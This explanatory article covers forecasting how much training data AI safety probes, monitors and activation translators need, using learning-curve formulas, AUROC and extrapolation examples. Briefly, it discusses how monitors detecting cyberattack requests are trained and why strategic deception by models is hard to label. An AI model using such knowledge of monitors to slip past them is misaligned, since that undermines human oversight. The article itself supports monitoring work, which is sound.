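# Forecasting the data a probe, monitor or translator will need from its learning curve

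## What is a learning curve, and what does it forecast?

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of examples in its training set. The error usually falls as the set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Engineers measure the early part of the curve with the data they have and extend it to estimate how much more they need. AI developers face this question when they build tools to oversee a language model, since most such tools learn from examples, which cost money.

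Suppose a team wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It has trained a detector on 2,000 requests, each labelled harmful or harmless, but the detector's error is still above the team's target. The team might need 500 more labelled requests, or 50,000. It might also find that no number is enough, because the error can level off at a floor that more data of the same kind won't lower. If that floor is above the target, the team should spend its budget on a different detector or a different kind of data.

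### Probes, monitors and translators

A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and converts the result back into words. The lists in the middle are its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain, because they hold much of the information the model has computed about a text in a form that people cannot easily read.

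A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Developers run labelled texts through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. The language model does not change. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted a linear probe with 3,584 weights to a model with seven billion parameters. Because a probe has so few weights, tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough to train it, as Checkervarty notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). These examples are almost always synthetic conversations written by another language model, because real conversations showing the behaviour developers most want to catch are scarce.

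A monitor is any component that scores a deployed model's inputs, outputs or activations for signs of harm. It may be a probe with an alarm threshold or a second language model prompted to judge each conversation. The language model has no training set of its own in this role, and therefore no learning curve. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. Their training data included attack prompts and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, both labelled by cybersecurity experts, as well as ordinary user traffic and synthetic multi-turn conversations.

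A translator is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the underlying text has a positive sentiment. They used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and tasks that involve predicting the words just before or after the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this mixture as standard.

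*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards a close match. After a warm-up on summaries written by a language model, the method needs only activations from ordinary text, with no questions and answers.

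The cost of one more training example varies widely. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Each label cost $0.083 from crowdworkers and $0.001 from the language model GPT-5.2, so 10,000 more labels would cost $830 or about $10. An example costs more if its text must also be generated. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of the preference data used to train chatbots, generating and labelling one pair of answers cost one to two cents.

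Monitors tend to cost more. Experts' time is more expensive than crowdworkers', and long inputs need more memory and computation. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens (word fragments), the activations did not fit in their processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. Some labels are hard to get at any price. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. For example, a model that lies because its instructions cast it as a liar may only be role-playing.

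Training examples for a translator mostly require computing time, since any text can be turned into prediction exercises. Karvonen and colleagues needed the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 processor to train on their million examples with an eight-billion-parameter model, or 0.036 seconds per example. The round-trip method takes more computation because it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and Anthropic describes it as expensive. Question-and-answer training has a different limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it works only where researchers can find out what the activations contain, which keeps the range of examples narrow.

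### From a training set to a curve

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average. In slightly simplified notation:

R̄(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

Here Sₙ is a random training set of n examples, A(Sₙ) is the model that training procedure A produces from it, and R is that model's expected error on new examples. E is the average over all the training sets of size n that the team might have drawn. The error from a single set can differ a good deal from this average. Because the team will train its final detector on only one set, the detector's error could differ from the forecast even if the team knew the curve exactly.

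Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training steps or epochs, which are complete passes over the data. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. It shows the effect of further training on the same dataset, so it can't tell a reader whether buying more labels would help. If a probe trained on 2,000 examples stops improving after 50 epochs, the optimiser has extracted what it can from those examples, but another 2,000 might still help. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain that more iterations extract more information from a fixed number of observations, while more observations provide new information.

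The two plots are easiest to confuse when every training step draws fresh data, as in the round-trip training of translators, because the number of examples then grows with the number of steps. But a snapshot taken halfway through a long run can still differ from a model trained to completion on half the data, for instance because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

A team can't average over all possible training sets, so it estimates the curve at a few chosen sizes, which Mohr and van Rijn call anchors. Our team might hold out 400 of its 2,000 examples for testing and take anchors at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. At each anchor it draws several random subsets of that size, trains a new probe on each one, scores every probe on the same test set, and averages the scores. These averages form a partial curve. Doubling the size from one anchor to the next is sensible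 because gains tend to shrink as data accumulate, so evenly spaced anchors would crowd into the flat part of the curve.

Published studies use the same plan at different scales. Checkervarty trained probes at seven anchors from 10 to 590 examples, with eight draws at each. Wu and Wei used ten anchors from 32 to a million labels, with three random seeds at each and a fixed test set of 36,000 examples.

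Small datasets cause problems at both the largest and smallest anchors. The team's largest anchor uses all 1,600 examples, so there is only one possible subset, and repeated draws cannot show how much the result would vary with a fresh set of 1,600. This matters because the largest anchor is closest to the region the team wants to forecast. At the small anchors, training settings can distort the curve. Settings tuned once on the full data can make performance at these anchors look worse than it needs to, which exaggerates the slope and the apparent value of more labels. Viering and Loog recommend retuning the settings for each training set.

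What a learning curve measures also depends on the test set. Checkervarty trained on synthetic conversations and tested on 14 other collections of conversations, so those curves show how performance on text from other sources changes with the amount of synthetic training data. If the test examples had come from the same generator as the training examples, the curves would have measured performance on an easier task.

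### Error rates

A probe gives each case a score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe might give four harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. There are 20 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The first two harmful requests outscore all five harmless ones, the third outscores four, and the last outscores three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Wu and Wei plot probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.15 here. Probe error replaces R in the definition of the curve above, although it is based on pairs of cases, while an ordinary error rate counts single cases.

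A deployed monitor needs a threshold to turn its scores into alarms. If it flags every request that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four harmful requests and flags one of the five harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 75%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the true-positive rate to 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

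A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases it includes. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions that looked like attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attacks. A team that sets a false-positive target for a monitor therefore needs to specify which harmless traffic the target covers.

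Test sets of modest size add noise to all of these numbers. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless test cases, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 by the usual formula, so noise can easily hide a gain of 0.01 between two anchors.

### Two forecasts from one curve

A team can fit a curve to a partial learning curve and use the fit to forecast the error at a given amount of data, say 10,000 labels. The team can use the same fit to forecast the data requirement, which is the smallest n at which the error R̄(n) reaches a given target.

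A method that accurately forecasts the error at a given number of labels may still be poor at forecasting how many labels a target error requires, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. Wu and Wei measured probes that judge whether statements are true, on models of up to seven billion parameters with up to 10,000 labels each. Their fitted curve put the largest model's probe error at 0.14 with 10,000 labels and predicted that it would need 14,900, roughly half as many again, to reach 0.13. Most people would consider an error forecast that misses by 0.01 excellent, but at this point on the curve the same miss changes the data requirement by thousands of labels. The change is larger where the curve is flatter.

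The first question always has an answer, because every amount of data gives some error, but the second may have none. In the same experiments, the probe on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) still had an error of 0.18 after a million labels, while the probe on the largest (72 billion) reached 0.056. If the target is 0.10, no useful number of labels will get the team with the small model there. The team needs to learn this from the partial curve, but if the curve is still falling at the last anchor, it may be hard to tell where it will level off.

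### Where the practice comes from

Viering and Loog trace the learning curve to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. His subjects had to reproduce what they had already seen, so his curves did not measure performance on new material. The theoretical study of learning curves in the machine-learning sense goes back at least to 1965.

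Statisticians have long calculated how many subjects a study will need to detect an effect of a given size. These calculations require assumptions about the size of the effect and the noise in the data. Learning-curve forecasts replace some of those assumptions with measurements from smaller training sets.

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied this idea to classifiers that took a long time to train. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) fitted curves to the errors of classifiers trained on smaller sets, then used the curves to predict how each classifier would do if trained on the whole database. A laboratory could then drop the poor candidates without training them on all the data.

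Progressive sampling trains a model on a small sample, then retrains it on larger and larger samples until accuracy stops improving. In 1996, George John and Pat Langley studied samples that grow by a fixed amount, and in 1999, Foster Provost, David Jensen and Tim Oates studied samples that grow by a constant factor. This method needs no long-range forecast, but the next batch of data must already be available.

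Medical researchers have a problem closer to a safety team's, because they may not yet have recruited the patients they need. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes how they fit a learning curve to pilot data and look for the smallest sample with which a model reaches a performance level set in advance.

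## What shapes do learning curves take when more data keeps helping?

A learning curve that keeps improving usually has three regions. In the small-data region, the classifier is close to guessing, and a few more examples barely help. The error then falls steadily in the power-law region and levels off in the irreducible-error region. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) credits this division to 2017 work by Joel Hestness and colleagues.

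The length of the first region depends on the task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data generated by several layers of nested rules. A network learns little from such data until it has enough examples to detect the lowest layer of rules, so the curve is S-shaped. Each extra layer multiplies the number of examples at which the curve turns. A probe can often skip most of this region because the language model has already converted the text into useful features.

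A partial curve may cover only one or two of the regions. To extend it, a team has to choose a formula, and formulas that agree at the measured dataset sizes can disagree widely at larger ones.

### The main formulas

The simplest formula for the middle region is the power law:

E = b n^(−a)

Here E is the error after n examples, b is the error the formula gives for a single example, and the exponent a determines how fast the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−a), whether from 100 to 200 examples or from 10,000 to 20,000. On log-log axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −a.

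A learning curve that is still improving can appear to have levelled off when plotted as accuracy. For example, a classifier might have an error of 20% with 100 examples, and that error might halve each time the data grow tenfold (a power-law exponent of about 0.30).

| Examples | Error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 80% | |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 5 points |
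| 100,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |

Doubling the data from 50,000 examples to 100,000 removes 19% of the remaining errors, the same share as doubling it from 100 to 200. On ordinary axes the accuracy appears to stall, because the later doubling raises it only from 96.9% to 97.5%. If the errors are missed attacks, raising accuracy from 95% to 97.5% halves the number that get through.

Most real tasks also need a floor, c:

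E = c + b n^(−a)

On log-log axes this line bends and flattens as the error nears c. Subtracting c from every error would straighten it, but the team has to estimate c from the bend, which can be tiny. For example, a curve with a 4% floor and an exponent of 0.43 has the same errors at 100 and 1,000 examples as the curve in the table. At 316 examples the errors are still close, 13.8% with the floor and 14.1% without it, but at 100,000 they are 4.8% and 2.5%.

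The alternatives differ mainly in how they start and how they approach the floor. In the next table, c is always the floor and k is a number of examples that sets the scale. The literature often uses abbreviations such as POW4, where the digit is the number of constants.

| Formula | Other constants | Shape on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law (POW4): E = c + b(n + h)^(−a) | b and a as before; h acts like a head start of h examples | Nearly flat, then falling, then level at c |
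| Exponential (EXP3): E = c + b e^(−n/k) | b is the starting error above the floor; every k examples remove 63% of what is left of it | Flat, then a steep drop near k, then abruptly level |
| Logarithmic (LOG2): E = s − b ln n | s is the error at one example; b sets the drop per doubling | Bends down ever more steeply and reaches zero |
| Arctan: E = c + b[1 − (2/π) arctan(n/k)] | b is the starting error above the floor; half of it is gone at k | Flat, then falling with a slope of at most 1, then level |
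| Hill (MMF4): E = c + b/(1 + (n/k)^a) | b and k as for arctan; a sets the steepness | Flat, then falling with a slope of at most a, then level |
| Weibull (WBL4): E = c + b e^(−(n/k)^a) | b as for arctan; 63% of it is gone at k; a below 1 stretches the fall out, a above 1 sharpens it | Flat, then a steepening fall, then level |

Under the logarithmic formula, every doubling of the data improves the score by the same number of percentage points. Viering and Loog note that this must eventually fail for any score with a limit, since an error can't fall below zero. The exponential formula also gives optimistic forecasts, because under it a fixed number of extra examples always removes the same share of the error above the floor. Under a power law, removing that share again takes more data each time.

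### Why power laws appear at all

Ordinary statistics offers one explanation. Suppose a classifier has a fixed number of weights and is trained on n examples, where n is much larger than the number of weights. The error in each weight then shrinks as 1/√n, just as the error in the share of heads does over n coin tosses. If the loss grows in proportion to this error, the loss above the floor also falls as 1/√n. If the loss is smooth and lowest at the best weights, a small error raises it only in proportion to the error's square, so the loss above the floor falls as 1/n. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that this holds for virtually any model with a finite number of parameters once the examples outnumber them.

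For classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, the excess cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimises) is about d/(2n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels. This result, which Viering and Loog review, assumes that the model can represent the true relationship. A probe with 3,584 weights, like Wu and Wei's, would have an excess of 0.018 at 100,000 labels and 0.0018 at a million.

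A linear probe meets part of the assumption because it trains on fixed activations, so its number of weights is also fixed. But a team with a few hundred labels has far fewer examples than weights, so the formula does not yet apply. The formula also requires training and test cases from the same source, so it does not cover a probe trained on synthetic conversations and tested on real ones.

Learning theory's worst-case guarantees, which researchers sometimes cite as a further reason to expect 1/√n, are upper limits on the error, and the true curve can fall much faster. Viering and Loog give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If two equally common classes are far enough apart, it mislabels a new example only when all n training examples come from the other class, so its error falls exponentially, as 2^(−n).

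On large neural networks, researchers mostly measure exponents below 0.5, which the statistical argument cannot produce. Hutter's explanation is that data contain a long tail of rare cases. In his toy model, every example belongs to one of many kinds. The learner memorises the answer for each kind it has seen and errs only on kinds that are new to it. If kind i has probability θᵢ, the expected error is:

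E(n) = Σᵢ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that the test case is of kind i, multiplied by the chance that none of the n training examples was.

If attacks come in ten equally common kinds, the error after n examples is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% after 50 examples. Real frequencies are usually less even. In typical text, for example, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern called Zipf's law. If the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error follows a power law with exponent α/(1+α). With α = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and the error is about 8.9% after 100 examples and 0.9% after 10,000. With α = 0.1 the exponent is 0.09, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. Progress slows because the common kinds appear early, and after n examples most of the remaining errors come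 from kinds that turn up about once in n cases.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) generalises the idea, arguing that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often the learner meets each situation, and less on the learner itself. Uniform surroundings give an exponential curve, while a long tail of rare situations gives a power law.

However, the tail is finite in practice, which can make the error fall faster than a power law predicts. Hutter applied his model to the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but with more data the true error fell faster because the list of words was finite. Synthetic training data written from a fixed list of scenarios could produce the same effect.

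A linear probe does not match Hutter's model exactly, because it can't store a separate answer for every kind of attack, and learning about one kind often helps with similar ones. Hutter calls the model unrealistic for deep learning and does not know whether the formula for the exponent holds outside it. Rare kinds of attack could still slow a probe's progress if its weights can accommodate them, and would add to its error floor if they can't. When labels contain mistakes, Hutter expects the error to be the sum of a floor, the statistical 1/√n or 1/n term, and the power law from rare cases.

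Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a geometric explanation of the exponent. They treat the examples as points on a d-dimensional surface within the much larger space of possible inputs, and assume that the right answer varies smoothly along it. A network with more parameters than examples predicts well near its training points. With n training examples, the distance from a test case to the nearest one shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. Because the loss depends on this distance, the exponent is proportional to 1/d.

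Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived an exponent of about 4/d for growth in model size, where d is the dimension of the surface the data lie on. If the same exponent holds for data, it is 0.2 when d is 20, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many examples. Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks on answers generated by another network, which let them choose d. The exponents closely matched 4/d, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

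Their theory also has a version for linear models, which suits a probe better. If the variance along the i-th most variable direction in activation space falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as n^(−α) as long as the weights outnumber the examples. A team could measure these variances without labels. However, the derivation assumes noiseless labels, squared-error loss and a target that draws on all the directions at random, whereas a probe's target may depend on only a few. Viering and Loog also describe counterexamples from Gaussian processes, a related family of models, in which problems with identical variances have different learning curves.

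### Which formulas fit, and which predict

Much of the enthusiasm for power laws dates from 2017, when Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported them in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and depended mostly on the domain, while the network's design mainly changed the multiplier b. Viering and Loog object that the study did not compare the power law with other formulas or measure how well it fitted. The pattern also appeared only after the networks were heavily retuned at each training-set size. Later fits to error rates, using a formula with an error floor, gave larger exponents of about 0.3 to 0.7.

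In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, for language models, the power law held only if model size and computation grew along with the data. A probe stays the same size however many labels it gets, so a team should expect its error to stop falling at some point.

The formula that best fits the measured anchors is not always the one that best predicts the error at a larger size, as Mohr and van Rijn explain, and later comparisons tested the two separately. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on learning curves from 20 classifiers and 246 datasets. They compared 15 formulas and a baseline that repeats the last measured error. The table gives average ranks for some of them, from 1 (best) to 16. The forecasts are for the largest training set, so a forecast from the first 5% of the data has an extrapolation factor (forecast size divided by largest measured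 size) of about 20.

| Formula | Fit to measured anchors | Forecast from first 5% | Forecast from first 20% | Forecast from first 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 2.64 | 6.91 | 6.10 | 5.59 |
| Shifted power law | 3.28 | 6.48 | 5.98 | 5.65 |
| Weibull | 3.76 | 7.28 | 6.58 | 6.12 |
| Power law with floor | 7.67 | 7.41 | 7.00 | 7.34 |
| Exponential with floor | 8.60 | 8.23 | 8.98 | 9.48 |
| Logarithmic | 11.51 | 8.72 | 9.48 | 10.24 |
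| Pure power law | 11.89 | 9.28 | 10.46 | 11.02 |
| Last measured error | 15.58 | 7.27 | 6.77 | 5.16 |

The formulas with four constants fit the measured anchors far better than the rest, as expected given their extra flexibility, but they lose much of that advantage in forecasting. In forecasts from the first 5% of the data, the ordinary power law with a floor has an average rank less than one place behind that of the best formula in the table. No formula wins reliably, since even the leaders average around sixth place out of 16.

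The baseline's good forecasts are less impressive than they look because many of these curves had already flattened, so predicting no change was often right. A team can't use the baseline to estimate how much data it needs to reach a lower error, because the baseline implies that no amount will.

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found a similar gap between fit and prediction for 16 image classifiers. They left out each training-set size in turn and predicted its error from the other sizes. A power law with a floor fitted the data with an R² of 0.998, and its predictions missed by 1.04 percentage points on average. Adding a term raised R² to 0.999 but increased the average miss to 1.30 points. With the exponent fixed at the theoretical 0.5, the average miss was 1.42 points.

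A fitted curve can predict well even when its individual constants are unreliable. Hoiem and colleagues refitted one classifier's curve 100 times, each time with slightly different measurements at 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class. The estimated error at 400 images per class stayed stable, but the estimated floor varied widely. A slightly higher floor and a slightly steeper exponent can cancel each other out over the measured range, as in the 4% example above.

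Some older studies favoured other formulas. In one reviewed by Viering and Loog, a decision-tree method produced 86 learning curves that at least one formula fitted well. The exponential with a floor fitted best for 64 of them, and the power law with a floor fitted best for 13. But that study judged the formulas only by their fit to measured points. Viering and Loog conclude that no formula is universal and that the power law is only a good candidate.

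All of these formulas are also less accurate when a curve sometimes worsens with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that the shifted power law's typical squared error was more than ten times larger on such curves. For logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, the paper classed only 5.3% of curves as ill-behaved, about the share its test could flag by chance.

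### Curves with more than one slope

A curve can improve throughout and still not follow a single power law. Jain and colleagues studied image classifiers that had already learned from a large general dataset and then received as few as one to five new images per class. On log-log axes the error first followed a curve and only later a straight line. Their piecewise power law joins the two parts smoothly:

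log E = t₁ + t₂ log n + t₃ (log n)² up to a switching point N, and log E = t₄ + t₅ log n beyond it

The constants t₁, t₂ and t₃ set the height, initial slope and bend of the curved part. Requiring a smooth join fixes t₄ and t₅, so the formula has only four free constants, t₁, t₂, t₃ and N.

Across 16 image-classification datasets, this piecewise formula reduced the average forecast error by 37% compared with a plain power law. In one example, the plain power law overestimated the data requirement 12-fold because it extended the shallow early slope, while the piecewise formula overestimated it 1.9-fold. The switch point N is hard to find from the early anchors because many values fit them about equally well. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on complete learning curves from other datasets to predict N.

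Ethan Caballero and colleagues allow any number of slopes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

E = c + b n^(−a₀) × Πᵢ [1 + (n/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−aᵢfᵢ)

The floor c and height b mean the same as before, and a₀ is the initial exponent. Break i occurs around dᵢ examples and changes the exponent by aᵢ, and a smaller fᵢ makes the change more abrupt. On log-log axes, ignoring the floor, the curve is a chain of straight segments with rounded corners. With enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that the breaks are real. One break requires six constants and two require nine, but Checkervarty's probe curves had only seven anchors each.

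Caballero and colleagues report that their formula also extrapolates accurately, but it can't predict a break well beyond the last anchor. When n is much smaller than dᵢ, the term in square brackets is almost exactly 1 regardless of the size of the coming change, so the measured errors contain almost no information about that change.

Suppose the last anchor on the earlier power law, which has an exponent of 0.30, is at 1,600 examples, where the error is 8.7%. A fairly gradual break at 10,000 examples (f = 0.5) that either doubles the exponent or reduces it to zero would change the error at 1,600 by about 0.03 percentage points. With 400 test cases, the standard error from chance alone is 1.4 points. At 100,000 examples, the error would be about 1.25% if the curve steepened, 2.5% if it didn't change and 5% if it went flat. Measuring more carefully at the existing anchors could not realistically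 show which of these will happen.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that extrapolation is inherently uncertain even with flexible formulas, which is a reason to forecast a range of curves instead of one. Mohr and van Rijn note that a curve can plateau before improving again, so a flat stretch doesn't guarantee that more data will stop helping.

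Anticipating a distant break requires information from outside the partial curve, such as complete curves from similar tasks, which Jain and colleagues' method uses, or the number of weights. If a probe has 3,584 weights and the last anchor is at 1,600 labels, the theories above give a reason to expect a different slope once the number of labels is well above the number of weights.

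## How is a data requirement read off a partial curve, and how fast does error grow?

To estimate how many labels it needs from a handful of measured errors, a team fits its chosen formula to the partial curve, solves for the number of labels at which the formula reaches the target, and puts an interval around the answer. Small mistakes in measuring or fitting the curve can change the answer by thousands of labels.

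### Measuring the curve

The anchors should span as wide a range of sizes as the data allow. In *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018) trained a document classifier on 13 subset sizes, spaced roughly evenly on a log scale from 1% of each dataset to all of it. They repeated this on eight random shuffles of the data. Yan and colleagues used eight anchors per doubling, because the two per doubling in an earlier database could miss short stretches where the error rises. Fewer are enough if the team only wants to fit a smooth formula.

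Each subset stands in for a dataset the team might have collected at that size, so everything the team learns from data, including how to preprocess it and which layer to probe, has to come from the subset alone. For example, a team might standardise its activations before training a probe, by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If it computes these from all 1,600 training examples, a probe trained on 100 also benefits from the other 1,500. Its error may then be too low, which makes the curve look too flat and inflates the forecast requirement. Yan and colleagues accept such leakage when the aim is to save computing time on a complete dataset, but not when the aim is to estimate how much data to collect.

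Tuning settings only once, on the full data, causes the opposite problem. Johnson and colleagues found that settings tuned on half of a dataset performed very badly on 1% of it, and that retuning at every size cut their typical forecast error by about a third.

### Weighting and fitting

The usual fitting method, weighted least squares, looks for the constants that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ (eᵢ − c − b nᵢ^(−a))²

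Here eᵢ is the measured error at anchor nᵢ and wᵢ is that anchor's weight. With equal weights, a miss of one percentage point counts the same at 100 examples as at 1,600.

Larger anchors deserve more weight because their errors are less noisy. The result of training on a small subset depends heavily on which examples are in it. Larger anchors are also closer to the sizes the team wants to forecast, while the smallest may lie in the small-data region, where the power law does not apply.

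Johnson and colleagues compared weighting the points on a learning curve equally, by n, and by n/(e(1 − e)), where n is the number of training examples and e is the error rate. The third scheme comes from the binomial distribution, in which the share of errors in n independent trials has a variance of e(1 − e)/n. Statisticians usually weight a measurement by the inverse of its variance. If the error is 14.5% at 1,000 examples and 8% at 10,000, the point at 10,000 gets 10 times the weight under the linear scheme and about 17 times under the binomial one. Both schemes generally gave better forecasts than equal weights.

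The binomial argument is loose because n counts training examples, while an error rate is measured over test cases. If every probe is tested on the same 400 cases, part of the noise stays the same however large the training set is. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance at each anchor as a constant, which they attribute to random initialisation and optimisation, plus a term that falls as 1/n, so their weights level off at large anchors. They also divide each weight by the number of models trained at that size, so that an anchor doesn't gain influence just because it is quick to train more models there.

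Nobody has settled how best to weight the training-set sizes when fitting the curve. Goedhart, Klausch and van de Wiel (2022), in *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves*, weighted all sizes equally. They explain that random subsets of one dataset overlap, which makes the variance of the averages hard to assess. For example, two random subsets of 800 drawn from the same 1,600 examples share half their examples on average.

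If the team fixes the exponent a, the error is a linear function of n^(−a), so ordinary linear regression gives the best floor and height. To choose the exponent, Hoiem and colleagues try every value from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that fits best, with a mild penalty for distance from 0.5.

Trying every exponent also avoids a problem with general-purpose optimisers, which improve a starting guess step by step and may stop short of the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tested the standard procedure for language models, which starts from thousands of guesses and keeps the best result. On four published datasets, the procedure's fitting loss was still 2% to 180% above the minimum.

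A straight line on log-log axes is easier to fit, but it assumes the floor is zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six language models of different sizes with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

### Solving for the target

Let E* be the target error and n* the data requirement. Setting the fitted error equal to the target gives E* = c + b n*^(−a). Subtracting the floor and rearranging gives

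n* = (b/(E* − c))^(1/a)

The formula has an answer only if the target is above the floor. If it is, the team subtracts the number of examples it already has from that answer to find how many more to collect.

Suppose a team has measured errors with up to 10,000 examples and fitted the curve E = 0.05 + 3n^(−0.5), where E is the error and n is the number of examples. At 10,000 examples, the error is 0.08. Reaching 0.07 would take (3/0.02)² = 22,500 examples, so the team needs 12,500 more.

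Dividing n* by the largest size measured, N, gives the extrapolation factor:

n*/N = ((E_N − c)/(E* − c))^(1/a)

E_N is the fitted error at N. In the example, the error above the floor must fall by a factor of 1.5, from 0.03 to 0.02. With an exponent of 0.5, this requires 1.5² = 2.25 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.25, it would require 1.5⁴, or about five times as much.

To see how errors in the fit affect the answer, take logarithms and differentiate:

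ln n* = (1/a)[ln b − ln(E* − c)]

d ln n*/dE* = −1/(a(E* − c))

At a target of 0.07, the sensitivity is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100, so lowering the target by 0.001 raises ln n* by 0.1, which raises the requirement n* by about 10%. At a target of 0.06, the same step raises it by about 20%. The estimated requirement is off by about the same percentage if the fitted curve is 0.001 too high or too low near the target, or if the fitted floor is off by 0.001 while the other constants stay the same.

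The forecast becomes unstable as the target nears the floor. The curve is almost flat there, so a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated data requirement. Halving the gap between target and floor doubles this sensitivity, and so does halving the exponent. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) gives an image-recognition example in which errors of 1% to 6% in forecast accuracy led to errors of 120,000 to 310,000 images.

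Errors in the data forecast are also lopsided. At a target of 0.06, the example curve gives a requirement of 90,000. If the true curve is 0.005 lower, the team needs only 40,000, but if it is 0.005 higher, the team needs 360,000. Even when the error forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the amount of data needed can exceed the forecast by much more than it can fall below it.

### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

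So far the example has assumed that the floor is known. Now suppose the team has measured errors of 0.145 at 1,000 examples and 0.080 at 10,000. The curve with a floor of 0.05 passes through both points, but so does a pure power law with an exponent of about 0.258. Midway between them on a log scale, at 3,162 examples, the two curves differ by only about 0.004 (0.103 with the floor and 0.108 without). Their data requirements differ much more:

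| Target error | Examples needed with a floor of 0.05 | Examples needed with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 22,500 | about 17,000 |
| 0.06 | 90,000 | about 31,000 |
| 0.05 | No number is enough | about 62,000 |

If the floor is real and the team uses the pure power law to decide how much data to buy for a target error of 0.06, it will have about a third of what it needs. Its error will fall from 0.080 to about 0.067, and because the curve will still seem to be improving, the team may conclude that it needs just a little more data.

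A higher floor leaves less error for the power law to explain at the larger anchor, so the exponent must be steeper for the curve to fit the same two points. A floor of 0.025 with an exponent of 0.34 passes through both points, as does a floor of 0.07 with an exponent of 0.87. *Skaling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in fits to language-model losses, where other constants easily shift to offset a wrong floor.

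On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two power laws with a floor whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to up to 300 times the measured range, the two fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. The gap is much smaller for a team planning to double its dataset, but it has the same cause.

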